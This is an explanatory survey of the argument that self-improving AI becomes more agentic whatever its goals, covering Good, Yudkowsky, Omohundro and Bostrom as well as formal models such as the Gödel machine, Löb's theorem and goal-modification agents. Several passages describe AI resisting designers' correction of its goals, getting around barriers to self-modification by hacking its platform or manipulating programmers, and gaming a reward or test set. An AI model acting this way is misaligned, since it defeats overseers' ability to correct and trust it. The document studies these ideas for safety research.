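# Recursive self-improvement and agency: whether an AI that improves itself becomes more of an agent, whatever its goals

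## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system makes itself or its replacement better, including at making further improvements. According to an old argument in AI safety, an AI with almost any goal would benefit from this process and become more of an agent with each round, meaning better at planning, acting on its plans, and protecting its goal. If that is right, what the developers built the system to do would make little difference, and self-improvement would also make an AI with a bad goal better at pursuing it.

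Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads each bill, matches it to an order and queues a payment for someone in the finance team to approve. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. The prompts, memory, tools and control code that let the model work as an agent are called the scaffold. The company lets the agent edit this scaffold. Over a month, the agent adds a memory file on the quirks of each supplier and a retry loop so that a failed entry no longer ends the job. It also asks the finance team for permission to pay small bills without waiting for approval.

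Which of these changes made the agent more skilled, and which made it more of an agent?

A self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own weights (the learned numbers inside the model), code, memory, tools or goals, whether or not the change improves anything. A self-evolving agent is a deployed agent that rewrites its scaffold or weights in response to experience. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls changes to the scaffold the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because people and the agent can both inspect and edit the scaffold.

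### Skill and agency

Agency is the degree to which a system plans and acts over time, in varied situations, to bring about particular outcomes. Skill is how well the system does a given task. Other definitions of agency are in use, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted. Many of them separate agents from everything else. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt during multi-step tasks, and interact with its environment under little or no human oversight. Chen and colleagues count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone runs it once.

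The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo breaks agency into six parts, each a matter of degree. This approach is more useful than a yes-or-no definition for judging whether something has become *more* of an agent.

| Component | Meaning | More of it in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | The system's picture of the world includes itself and the effects of its behaviour | It works out that its own approval limit is what delays payments |
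| Planning | It considers many possible courses of action, long ones included | It lays out a week of payments before making any |
| Caring about consequences | It picks between plans by how good their outcomes would be | It compares the likely results of two ways to settle a bill, where before it followed a fixed procedure |
| Scale | Its choices respond to effects far away or far in the future | It pays a supplier early to keep next year's discount |
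| Coherence | Its parts work together on the plan it judges best | Its payment routine stops releasing bills that its fraud check has held back |
| Flexibility | It changes the plan when circumstances change | It finds another route when the bank's site is down |

A system can have much of one component and little of the rest. A satellite navigator responds to consequences in a small way by rerouting drivers around traffic, but it has no model of itself and plans no further than the destination. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses a different list (persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and an open environment) and similarly observes that each property appears alone in ordinary software, such as background programs that run for months and act without prompting.

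In the invoice example, the memory file mostly adds skill. Knowing that one supplier prints the tax on page two makes the agent faster but adds nothing to any row of the table. That changes if the file also lists unfinished tasks, such as a credit note to chase next month, because the agent's choices then start to depend on outcomes further off. The effect of the retry loop depends on how the agent retries. Repeating the same failed step five times makes the agent more reliable and, if anything, less flexible. If it instead works out why the entry failed and tries something else, it gains in planning and flexibility.

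It is harder to say whether the wider permissions make the system more of an agent. When the finance team grants them, the agent's skill and all six components stay the same. Yet the agent now acts in situations where it used to wait, and the definition of agency covers acting as well as planning. Many authors would call this a gain in autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's definition of agents as systems able to take increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions across several domains with limited outside control. The paper's experiments vary only the control part and hold effectiveness, generality and complexity of goals fixed, so the parts can be separated, at least in theory. Requesting the permissions, unlike receiving them, took some self-awareness, because the agent had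 to treat its own limits as one of the obstacles to paying the bill.

"More agentic" can therefore describe several different changes. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that a tendency to modify oneself towards coherence may be fairly different from rating one's options consistently, and that calling both "more agentic" obscures the difference. Ngo's list also gives no units, and attempts to measure agency numerically are recent.

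### Goals, successors and loops

A system pursues a final goal for the goal's own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If the invoice agent's final goal is to get bills paid correctly, then access to the payment system is an instrumental goal.

That "if" matters because the company chose the agent for paying bills correctly, and a system can do well at what its makers selected it for without having that as its own goal. An ant, for example, serves its colony without any notion of a colony. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals or shows behaviour that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by 29 governments, defines misalignment as a propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. The invoice agent may be able to pay a bill twice but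 have no tendency to do so.

A successor is the system that results from a round of improvement. It can be an edited version of the old system or a new one, and the difference hardly matters for the argument. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists what an agent might do if it had no direct access to its own code: break into the platform it runs on, manipulate its programmers into changing the code, or build a second agent with the code it prefers.

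People disagree about how much of this work the AI must do before the word "recursive" applies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also applies it to a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, even if no single program rewrites itself, provided that each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next. The wider sense suits questions about agency better because it leaves open who or what drives the process.

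Both senses require a feedback loop, a process whose outputs return to it as inputs. Much self-improvement lacks one. The notes on suppliers, for example, speed up the invoices but don't help the agent make its next edit to its scaffold. Notes on which *edits* had worked would help with that. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a test of whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates growth in the capacity to improve from better performance on tasks, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists the "improver" as a separate target of improvement, alongside the model, the scaffold and the environment.

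Chen and colleagues define "better" as better according to some evaluator, which might be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. For the invoice agent, the measure could be the share of payments that pass an audit. As long as the audit stays fixed and the agent can't change it, the agent is doing what they call bounded self-refinement. If the agent may rewrite the audit too, the process is open-ended, with no fixed outside standard.

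### Four steps that can fail separately

The claim that self-improvement makes an AI more of an agent whatever its goals combines four steps: motive, direction, preservation and compounding.

The motive step is that self-improvement serves almost any goal. It is one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and self-improvement, serve almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this thesis in papers from 2008 and 2012. For example, an agent that pays invoices or makes paperclips must keep running to do either, and can do more if it plans better. The step applies only if the goal leaves enough time and scope for self-improvement to help. An agent whose only goal is to clear this morning's pile of invoices by noon would waste the morning by redesigning itself. The agent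 must also see that improving itself would help. Arbital's version covers only agents that pursue consequences and understand that they have code and that this code is relevant to their goals. Even when self-improvement would help, a system may miss the opportunity or pass it up.

The claim also depends on the direction of improvement, which has to include agency as well as skill. Ngo gives the simplest argument for this: being more agentic helps an agent reach its goals, so an agent that can modify itself has an incentive to make itself more agentic. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger leaves open whether systems that become more intelligent also come to choose their actions based on the consequences.

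Krueger's example is a program that learns to label data and is scored on its accuracy. Some items are ambiguous, so better labelling will usually not bring the score to 100%, but swapping the test set for one with items of a single kind would. A system that chose actions for their effect on accuracy would make the swap if it could. However, a program can keep getting better at labelling for a long time without ever starting to treat the test as something to tamper with. Krueger suspects there may be levels of rationality that a system that starts below them cannot reach through self-improvement.

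The preservation step requires that the goal also survive the change. An agent judges a proposed change by the goal it has now. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) illustrates this with an agent that maximises the number of paperclips in the world. If the agent came to minimise them instead, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. But an agent with a reason to keep its goal may still fail to keep it. The invoice agent, for example, might shorten its own prompt to save time and lose the clause about checking for duplicates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* counts this kind of objective drift among the central difficulties for systems that modify themselves. If preservation failed, agency could still rise, but we could not be confident about which goal the added agency would serve, so we could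 no longer predict that bad goals gain strength along with good ones.

Compounding requires each round of improvement to make the next one larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether AI progress speeds up depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. In an invented example with two links, a system that is 1% better makes AI research 0.8% more productive, and research that is 1% more productive makes the successor 0.5% better. The product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so a first improvement of 10% leads to one of 4%, then 1.6%, then 0.64%. The improvements shrink toward zero, and the total gain is a little over 17%. If the elasticities were 1.5 and 0.8 instead, the product would be 1.2, so a first improvement of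 10% would lead to one of 12%, then 14.4%, and the rounds would keep growing.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds three factors that a simple product leaves out: each cycle of the loop takes time, some of the gain may be lost in testing, training and deploying a successor, and improvements may get harder to find as capability advances. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for AI that gets better at the benchmarks of AI research without getting better at much else. So a loop could keep increasing an AI's skill without making it more of an agent.

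### Three routes to more agency

A successor could become more of an agent than the system before it in three different ways. These roughly match the reasons Grace collects for expecting goal-directed AI: pressure within the system towards coherence, the effects of training, and economic value.

The AI may choose a change that makes it more of an agent. For example, an invoice agent might work out that planning further ahead would get more bills paid, and write itself a planning module.

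Training or testing may select for agency. Suppose the company tries fifty versions of the scaffold and keeps the one that clears the most invoices. If the versions that plan further ahead clear more, the company ends up with a more agentic system, even though no version aimed to become more agentic and nobody at the company asked for that. The line between selection and choice is blurry. Arbital describes an AI that, by optimising for some outcome, also optimises an internal property the outcome depends on, without explicitly modelling the link between them.

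People may also hand over control themselves. For example, the finance team may approve the request because the agent has made few mistakes and the queue is long. Anthropic describes this kind of delegation in its own engineering work, where people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes the corresponding dangers. In "passive" loss of control, people leave important decisions to AI systems because of competition and trust. In the power-seeking kind, a goal-directed agent gathers resources, preserves itself and resists interference because doing so helps with almost any objective.

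The words "regardless of goals" fit best when the AI itself chooses to become more agentic. Its goal gives it a reason to do so, and the bold part of the claim is that nearly any goal would. The result of selection depends on what the test rewards, so a test that rewards long plans will favour agency almost whatever the system's goals are, while one that penalises them will work against it. Delegation depends on what people need and which systems they trust, so a system with visibly bad goals should get fewer permissions.

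Even when the AI itself chooses whether to change, the claim applies only to systems that are already agents to some degree, whatever their goals. How much of an agent a system must already be is part of the dispute. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of "if this, then that" reflexes. It might tidy a house reliably and still be under no pressure to become more coherent, because no reflex leads it to consider changing itself.

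One event can also involve more than one route. The invoice agent asked for wider permissions, and the finance team granted them. If the agent asked because it had inferred that its approval limit was delaying payments, the request is a small instance of what the claim predicts. If it asked because its prompt told it to report every bottleneck, the extra agency came from the people who wrote the prompt and those who granted the permissions.

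## 1965 to 2014: the argument that almost any AI would want to improve itself

The best-known early version of the argument concerns only what a machine would be able to do. It appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). I. J. Good was a mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good's own note on the paper traces it to talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Much of it is a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory, and the passage that people still quote takes up a few lines:

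1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The third line follows from the first two almost by definition. The fourth changes "could" to "would", which requires something to set the machine to work. Good doesn't say that the machine wants anything. He calls it the last invention people need ever make, so presumably people would ask it for the next design. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes the passage with Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso allows for a machine that doesn't cooperate, but Good doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

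Others had similar ideas around the same time. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, cites Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Yampolskiy (2015) cites both Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who expected rapid evolution once programs had a real capacity for self-improvement. Minsky's machine improves its model of itself as well as its other abilities. That would be a gain in self-awareness, one of Ngo's six components of agency, whereas Good's machine only has to get better at design.

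### Seed AI

Good's machine designs other machines, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) described an AI that redesigns itself in a mailing-list post. Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The seed AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can invent nanotechnology.

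Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argues that once an AI has even primitive intelligence, it can serve as a tool for building more of the system. This loop can start at a much lower level of intelligence than Good's, which needs a machine that already outperforms every human at every intellectual task. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program, which had rules of thumb that could modify themselves, and was surprised that later projects hardly reused its design.

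A seed AI doesn't need to discover a reason to improve itself, because its builders design it to do so. In the 1999 post, Yudkowsky agreed with a correspondent that builders have to tell a system what to do, and called the opposite belief the "general motive" fallacy. That view is in tension with the later claim that almost any AI would try to improve itself.

The harder problem for a seed AI is keeping its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) advises designers to assume that the AI understands its own goal system and can alter it at will. Under that assumption, patching the code isn't enough to correct a goal. The AI will rebuild itself according to what it believes its goals to be, so a correction lasts only if it also changes those beliefs.

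In the same work, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. Its actions would cancel each other out, and if it could modify itself, he expects it would soon destroy itself or stall. If he is right, self-modification weeds out badly incoherent systems, which selects for agency without the AI choosing it. But a system can be coherent enough to survive its own edits and still be far from a long-range planner.

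### Omohundro's drives

The motive arrived with Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He calls self-improvement a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument, which Omohundro also set out in a ten-minute conference talk that March, runs as follows:

1. An AI has goals and tries to achieve them by acting. Omohundro treats this as part of what it means to be an AI, whether the system is a neural network or a theorem prover.
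2. A reasonably sophisticated AI can predict the consequences of its actions, and it picks those most likely to achieve its goals.
3. One kind of action is to change its own software or hardware.
4. Some changes, such as a faster algorithm or a better way of learning, would help it at every later moment.
5. So it will be strongly motivated to find such changes and make them.

A system that can predict the effects of changing itself will favour changes that serve its current goal, even if that goal doesn't mention self-improvement. "Want" can be shorthand here. Salib (2024) notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that arguments of this kind require only that systems act as if they had wants.

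Whether an AI gains from improving itself depends on how long it has left to use the improvement. For example, a hypothetical chess robot that wins half its games and has 1,000 left to play expects 500 wins. If rewriting its search routine takes the time of 10 games and raises its win rate to 60%, it can expect 990 × 0.6 = 594 wins, so it should rewrite itself. With only 20 games left, it should play on, because the rewrite would reduce its expected wins from 10 to 10 × 0.6 = 6. The two choices break even with 60 games left. Omohundro concludes that nearly every AI has a strong motive to improve itself partly because he assumes that AI systems can last forever, which gives them unlimited time to benefit.

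The rewrite might also garble the robot's goal so that it never tries to win again. With 1,000 games left, the rewrite is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below about 16%. Omohundro therefore expects AIs to study themselves closely before they change anything, and to improve themselves once they find a safe way. Salib later argued that this worry weakens the motive for self-improvement, because an AI has reason to fear its own improved successor.

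Omohundro thinks designers could not simply block self-improvement, because an intelligent system would treat a barrier as one more problem to solve. For a system with no access to its code, he expects much the same workarounds as Arbital lists. If its designers gave it an aversion to editing its own code, it might build an improved copy or hand the work to an outside assistant. These workarounds are plausible if the system is averse only to making the edits itself, since it would still value the result. They are less likely if it doesn't value the result either, and Omohundro concedes in the paper that very carefully formulated constraints might hold. In the talk, he is more pessimistic and calls the attempt hopeless.

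### Guarding the utility function

Omohundro also argues that AIs will want to be rational in the economist's sense, which means acting to maximise the expected value of a utility function. This function scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. An AI would protect its utility function for the same reason that the paperclip maximiser resists a change of goal. If an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books, the agent will destroy what it used to value, and by its original standards that may be worse than being destroyed itself. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system.

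Omohundro expects an AI to keep several copies of its utility function, check them for errors, and take special care during self-modification, when an unwanted change could slip in. He also expects it to try to write its goals out explicitly, because goals that are only implicit in messy code probably won't survive later edits. But if the AI misreads the code and writes down a slightly wrong goal, it will protect that goal just as carefully.

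An AI that protects its own goal may still build AIs with different goals, choosing whatever goals it thinks useful. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, might need a lot of sorting done and build a helper whose only goal is to find better sorting algorithms. He also imagines designers who limit each robot to one child. Unless they word the rule carefully, a robot could obey it by building one child that is free to build many.

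### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is the "whatever its goals" part of the argument. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom admits that self-modification complicates it, because a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

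Bostrom defines a convergent instrumental value as something that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across many final goals and many situations. From this he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. The inference depends on agents noticing that the thing is useful, which he says becomes more likely as intelligence rises. He therefore concentrates on superintelligent agents, which are far better at such reasoning than any human. The early rounds of self-improvement are less certain, because the system that takes the first step is the least likely to recognize that improving itself would be useful.

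He also drops the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's list includes cognitive enhancement, meaning better rationality and intelligence, because better decisions make any goal easier to reach. But an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own, and some agents may have goals that involve staying ignorant. Enhancement also takes time, storage and processing power, and an agent's need for intelligence can fall. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom claims a very high value for enhancement only in the special case where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, with the power to shape the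 future as it prefers.

A footnote on resources suggests that even an agent with a limited goal may still have the motive. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to check and recheck that it had made 32. This applies only if the agent can keep checking without giving up anything it cares about. The invoice agent has a noon deadline, so rechecking would take time it could put to better use.

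Bostrom calls the preservation of one's final goals "goal-content integrity". He considers it in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care about any particular copy as long as something with its goals survives. Both he and Omohundro allow exceptions.

| Why an agent might change its final goal | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is partly about the agent's own goals | Its utility is the total time for which its stored utility function equals zero | It wants to become an agent that compassion motivates |
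| Storing the goal is expensive | It deletes parts it is unlikely to use | The same |
| Others can see the goal | It adds a taste for revenge, to deter attackers | It makes keeping promises a final goal, to win partners' trust |
| Others care what the goal is | Not listed | It changes the goal to please or frustrate them |

Omohundro considers the first two cases unlikely in practice. The social cases are harder to dismiss, because an AI's developers care what its goals are and may be able to replace it. If an AI expected its developers to delete it unless its goals changed, a small change might serve its present goals better than deletion would.

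In a 2014 commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher doubted that such cases make sense. He suspected that an agent trying to attract partners would keep its old goals and only pretend to have new ones. That seems right if the partners see only its behaviour, but in Bostrom's example they verify the goal itself, so they would detect the pretence. Danaher's other point is more damaging. If final goals change this easily, Bostrom can rely less on their stability elsewhere in his argument that AI is dangerous. *Superintelligence* nevertheless keeps the same values and exceptions.

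### How much agency the argument assumes

Omohundro's first two premises assume that the system has goals, looks ahead and chooses actions by their consequences. To consider rewriting itself, it must also treat its own code as part of the world. It therefore already has three of Ngo's six components of agency: planning, caring about consequences and self-awareness. An ordinary chess program has almost none of this outside the game, because it searches through moves and rewriting its own code isn't a move. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects on these grounds that such a program's goal has no meaning beyond the space it searches.

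The improvements Omohundro lists first, such as faster algorithms and more compact representations, mostly add skill. His claim that agency itself rises relies on the separate argument about rationality. He had already made that argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), where he says that self-improvement pushes systems towards the design of an economic agent. In a fuller abstract of that paper, he says that self-improvement causes four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

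Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so by definition any agent that becomes more intelligent also becomes a better planner. This leaves open whether a system without goals of its own would acquire them by becoming more capable.

The idea that improvements compound gets the least support. Good doesn't estimate how much each machine would improve on the last. Omohundro says a good change brings benefits forever, but this describes a single lasting gain. The chess robot keeps its 60% win rate, but its next improvement may be harder to find. Bostrom's 2012 paper doesn't address growth rates, and his book treats the speed of an intelligence explosion as a separate question.

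In a 2002 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky was more cautious than his picture of seed AI might suggest. He separated weak self-improvement, which is ordinary learning, from strong self-improvement, in which a system deliberately modifies its own content or code. He warned against assuming that growth would be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later. Self-improvement had been on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early landmark of AI research, but *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that attempts to build a system that could improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. These failures don't show whether indefinite self-improvement is impossible or the programs of the time were too weak to start it.

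## 2003 to 2016: mathematical models of an agent that can rewrite itself

Omohundro argued that an AI would improve itself while protecting its goal. Other researchers have tried to settle parts of the argument mathematically by defining an agent that can change its own code and working out which changes it would make.

### The Gödel machine

One such model is older than Omohundro's papers. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to write mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

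The machine has a utility function, which in the standard version is the reward it can expect between now and the end of its life. It starts with two programs running side by side. One is a problem solver that deals with the outside world and needn't be very good. The other searches for proofs:

1. The designers write down axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever they know about the environment, the utility function and the machine's own starting code.
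2. The searcher tries out short programs that write a candidate rewrite and derive theorems about it from the axioms.
3. It stops when it has proved that running the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching on.
4. The machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

"Searching on" in step 3 covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine therefore won't make a rewrite with a small gain if waiting has a higher expected gain, which is why Schmidhuber calls its self-changes globally optimal. The proof must also count the effects of all later rewrites that the proposed rewrite makes possible.

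The machine may even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is an improvement according to the old one. Schmidhuber's design therefore included a form of goal preservation five years before Omohundro predicted that AI systems would have a drive to preserve their goals.

How the machine changes itself depends on its task. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends 10 of those years building itself faster hardware, much as Omohundro would expect. But he also considers an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. It would then plan less and be less flexible than when it started, even though the change was provably rational.

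### Why the guarantee is hard to use

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove to be one. It can never prove some improvements, because any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, since people couldn't prove those improvements either. That is a weak defence, because people often adopt improvements without proof, by trying something and keeping it if it works.

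For a real machine, time is the more serious limit. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs, and longer programs get far less of it. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰. If that program needs one second to produce a proof, the searcher might take 10²⁰ seconds to find it, or roughly three trillion years. Schmidhuber can still call the searcher optimal in the computer scientist's sense, because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could also rewrite the searcher to shrink the factor, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

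The proofs also depend on the axioms about the world. For the invoice agent, these would have to cover how suppliers, banks and the finance team respond to payments. The axioms can be probabilistic, and some changes need very little of this knowledge. Doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, is almost certainly worth the moment it takes. A new way of spotting fraud is much harder to prove useful. Schmidhuber's paper ends with the open question of which theorems to supply in advance so that a practical machine needn't derive them. The working systems now named after the Gödel machine test their rewrites instead of proving them useful.

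### Trusting a successor

Even with unlimited time, an agent that relies on proof would have trouble approving a successor that also relies on proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) models agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve more of the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that an action serves its goal, and it is deciding whether to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor is meant to find actions the AI hasn't thought of. It needs to prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true. Since the two share their axioms, the AI would have to prove that its own axioms are reliable.

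A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they already prove P. The argument goes like this:

1. Gödel's methods allow a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, so is the fact that L is provable, and the two together give P. So if L is provable, P is provable, and the axioms are strong enough to prove this too.
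3. Suppose the axioms also prove "if P is provable, then P". Joined to step 2, this gives "if L is provable, then P". But that is L itself, so L is provable.
4. By step 2, P is provable.

Now let P be "0 = 1". An AI that could prove its axioms reliable about every statement could prove that 0 = 1, and therefore that any action serves its goal. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can prove itself reliable about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

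The AI may be able to vouch for a successor with weaker axioms. For example, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that any given finite set of its own axioms is consistent. But then each generation could prove less than the one before.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a machine about to change its own code to become more intelligent, and finds that the machine can't even affirm that the reasoning it did before the change was sound. One way to avoid this problem is to let a second agent prove theorems but not act on them. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Its reasoning could then improve while the part that decides what to do stays the same, so it would gain skill with much less change to its agency.

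Löb's theorem limits how certain an AI can be that its goal will survive in its successor, but it doesn't make the successor any less reliable. An AI that insisted on proof would reject successors that were in fact sound. The theorem therefore stops self-improvement only in an AI that requires that certainty, since a less demanding one would go ahead on weaker evidence.

Later work has looked for agents that avoid this obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and proposes two replacements. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. They also sketch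 conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

### Three ways to judge a change of goal

An AI that can predict exactly what a change to itself will do may still judge that change by the wrong standard. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) set out to formalise Omohundro's claim about goal preservation and find where it fails.

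In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function, or of the policy (the rule for picking actions), that it will use from the next step on. It can always choose to keep what it has. The agent picks the action with the highest value Q, and the three types of agent differ in how they calculate Q.

| Agent | Value of an action | Goal that scores the future | Who the agent assumes will act |
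|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)] | Whatever goal it has by then | Itself, unchanged |
| Ignorant | Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)] | Its present goal | Itself, unchanged |
| Realistic | Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)] | Its present goal | Its changed self |

Here uₜ is the present utility function and uₜ₊₁ is the one the action installs. π is the present policy and πₜ₊₁ is the new one. E is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. V is the value of everything that follows, which the agent calculates the same way, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less.

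For a simple example, take an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. If it keeps that goal, it will make 100. It could switch to an easy goal that would give it a score of 1,000, but then it would make no paperclips. Ignoring the discount, the three types see the choice like this:

| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of switching | Choice | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Switches | 0 |
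| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either | 100 or 0 |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keeps its goal | 100 |

The hedonistic agent scores the switch by the new goal, so it prefers 1,000 to 100. The ignorant agent counts paperclips, but it assumes it will go on making them whatever it does to itself, so it sees no difference between switching and not switching. If the switch came with a faster machine that could make just one more paperclip, the agent would compare 101 with 100, switch, and then make no paperclips. Only the realistic agent sees that its changed self would stop making paperclips and counts this as a loss.

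Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program rewarded for winning. It finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. If the program is hedonistic, it does so, and may then care only about surviving and stopping anyone from changing the function back. They warn that systems built to maximise reward at each step, as in reinforcement learning, could have this flaw.

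For the realistic agent, they prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will make equally good choices, judged by the original goal. The agent may still edit itself, for instance to run faster. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, so a tie between two options can't lead to a harmful change. It also holds for any utility function that doesn't itself reward or punish self-modification, so for this one type of agent, the preservation step works for almost any goal.

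This result is limited support for Omohundro, because Everitt and colleagues defined the realistic agent as the one that maximises its original utility, and they themselves call its good performance "nearly tautological". The result is more useful for showing what his argument depends on. An agent has to foresee how a change will affect its behaviour, and it has to judge the outcome by its present goal. More intelligence might give an agent that foresight, but it wouldn't necessarily make it judge that way. A version of the hedonistic agent that does foresee its changed behaviour still switches goals.

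The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its own inputs. A realistic chess program won't change its goal, but it might alter the chessboard software to report a win.

If the original goal was wrong, an agent that preserves its goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the goal to develop with experience, the agent may rewrite itself so that it no longer learns what to value. It may also remove any exploration its designers built in, since exploring usually lowers expected utility somewhat. These changes would protect the goal but make the system less flexible, and flexibility is one of the things that make a system an agent.

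The model can't be used to test whether an agent would want to improve itself, because its realistic agent starts with the best possible policy and has nothing to gain from changing it.

### Small mistakes that grow

Real systems are never perfect optimisers. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep the model of Everitt and colleagues but let the agent choose options slightly worse than the best one. If its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, then by step t it may have lost as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ of the value it could still achieve, up to a maximum of all that value.

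Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can earn at most 1 unit of utility per step. Its total discounted future utility is then at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at step 11 and 0.82 at step 21. By step 45, the possible loss reaches the full 10.

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of 0.82 that lies 20 steps ahead counts today as 0.82 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.1, so the agent may accept a self-change that causes it. When the loss arrives, it is no longer small, and the agent that might have objected has been replaced by one with a different goal. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster.

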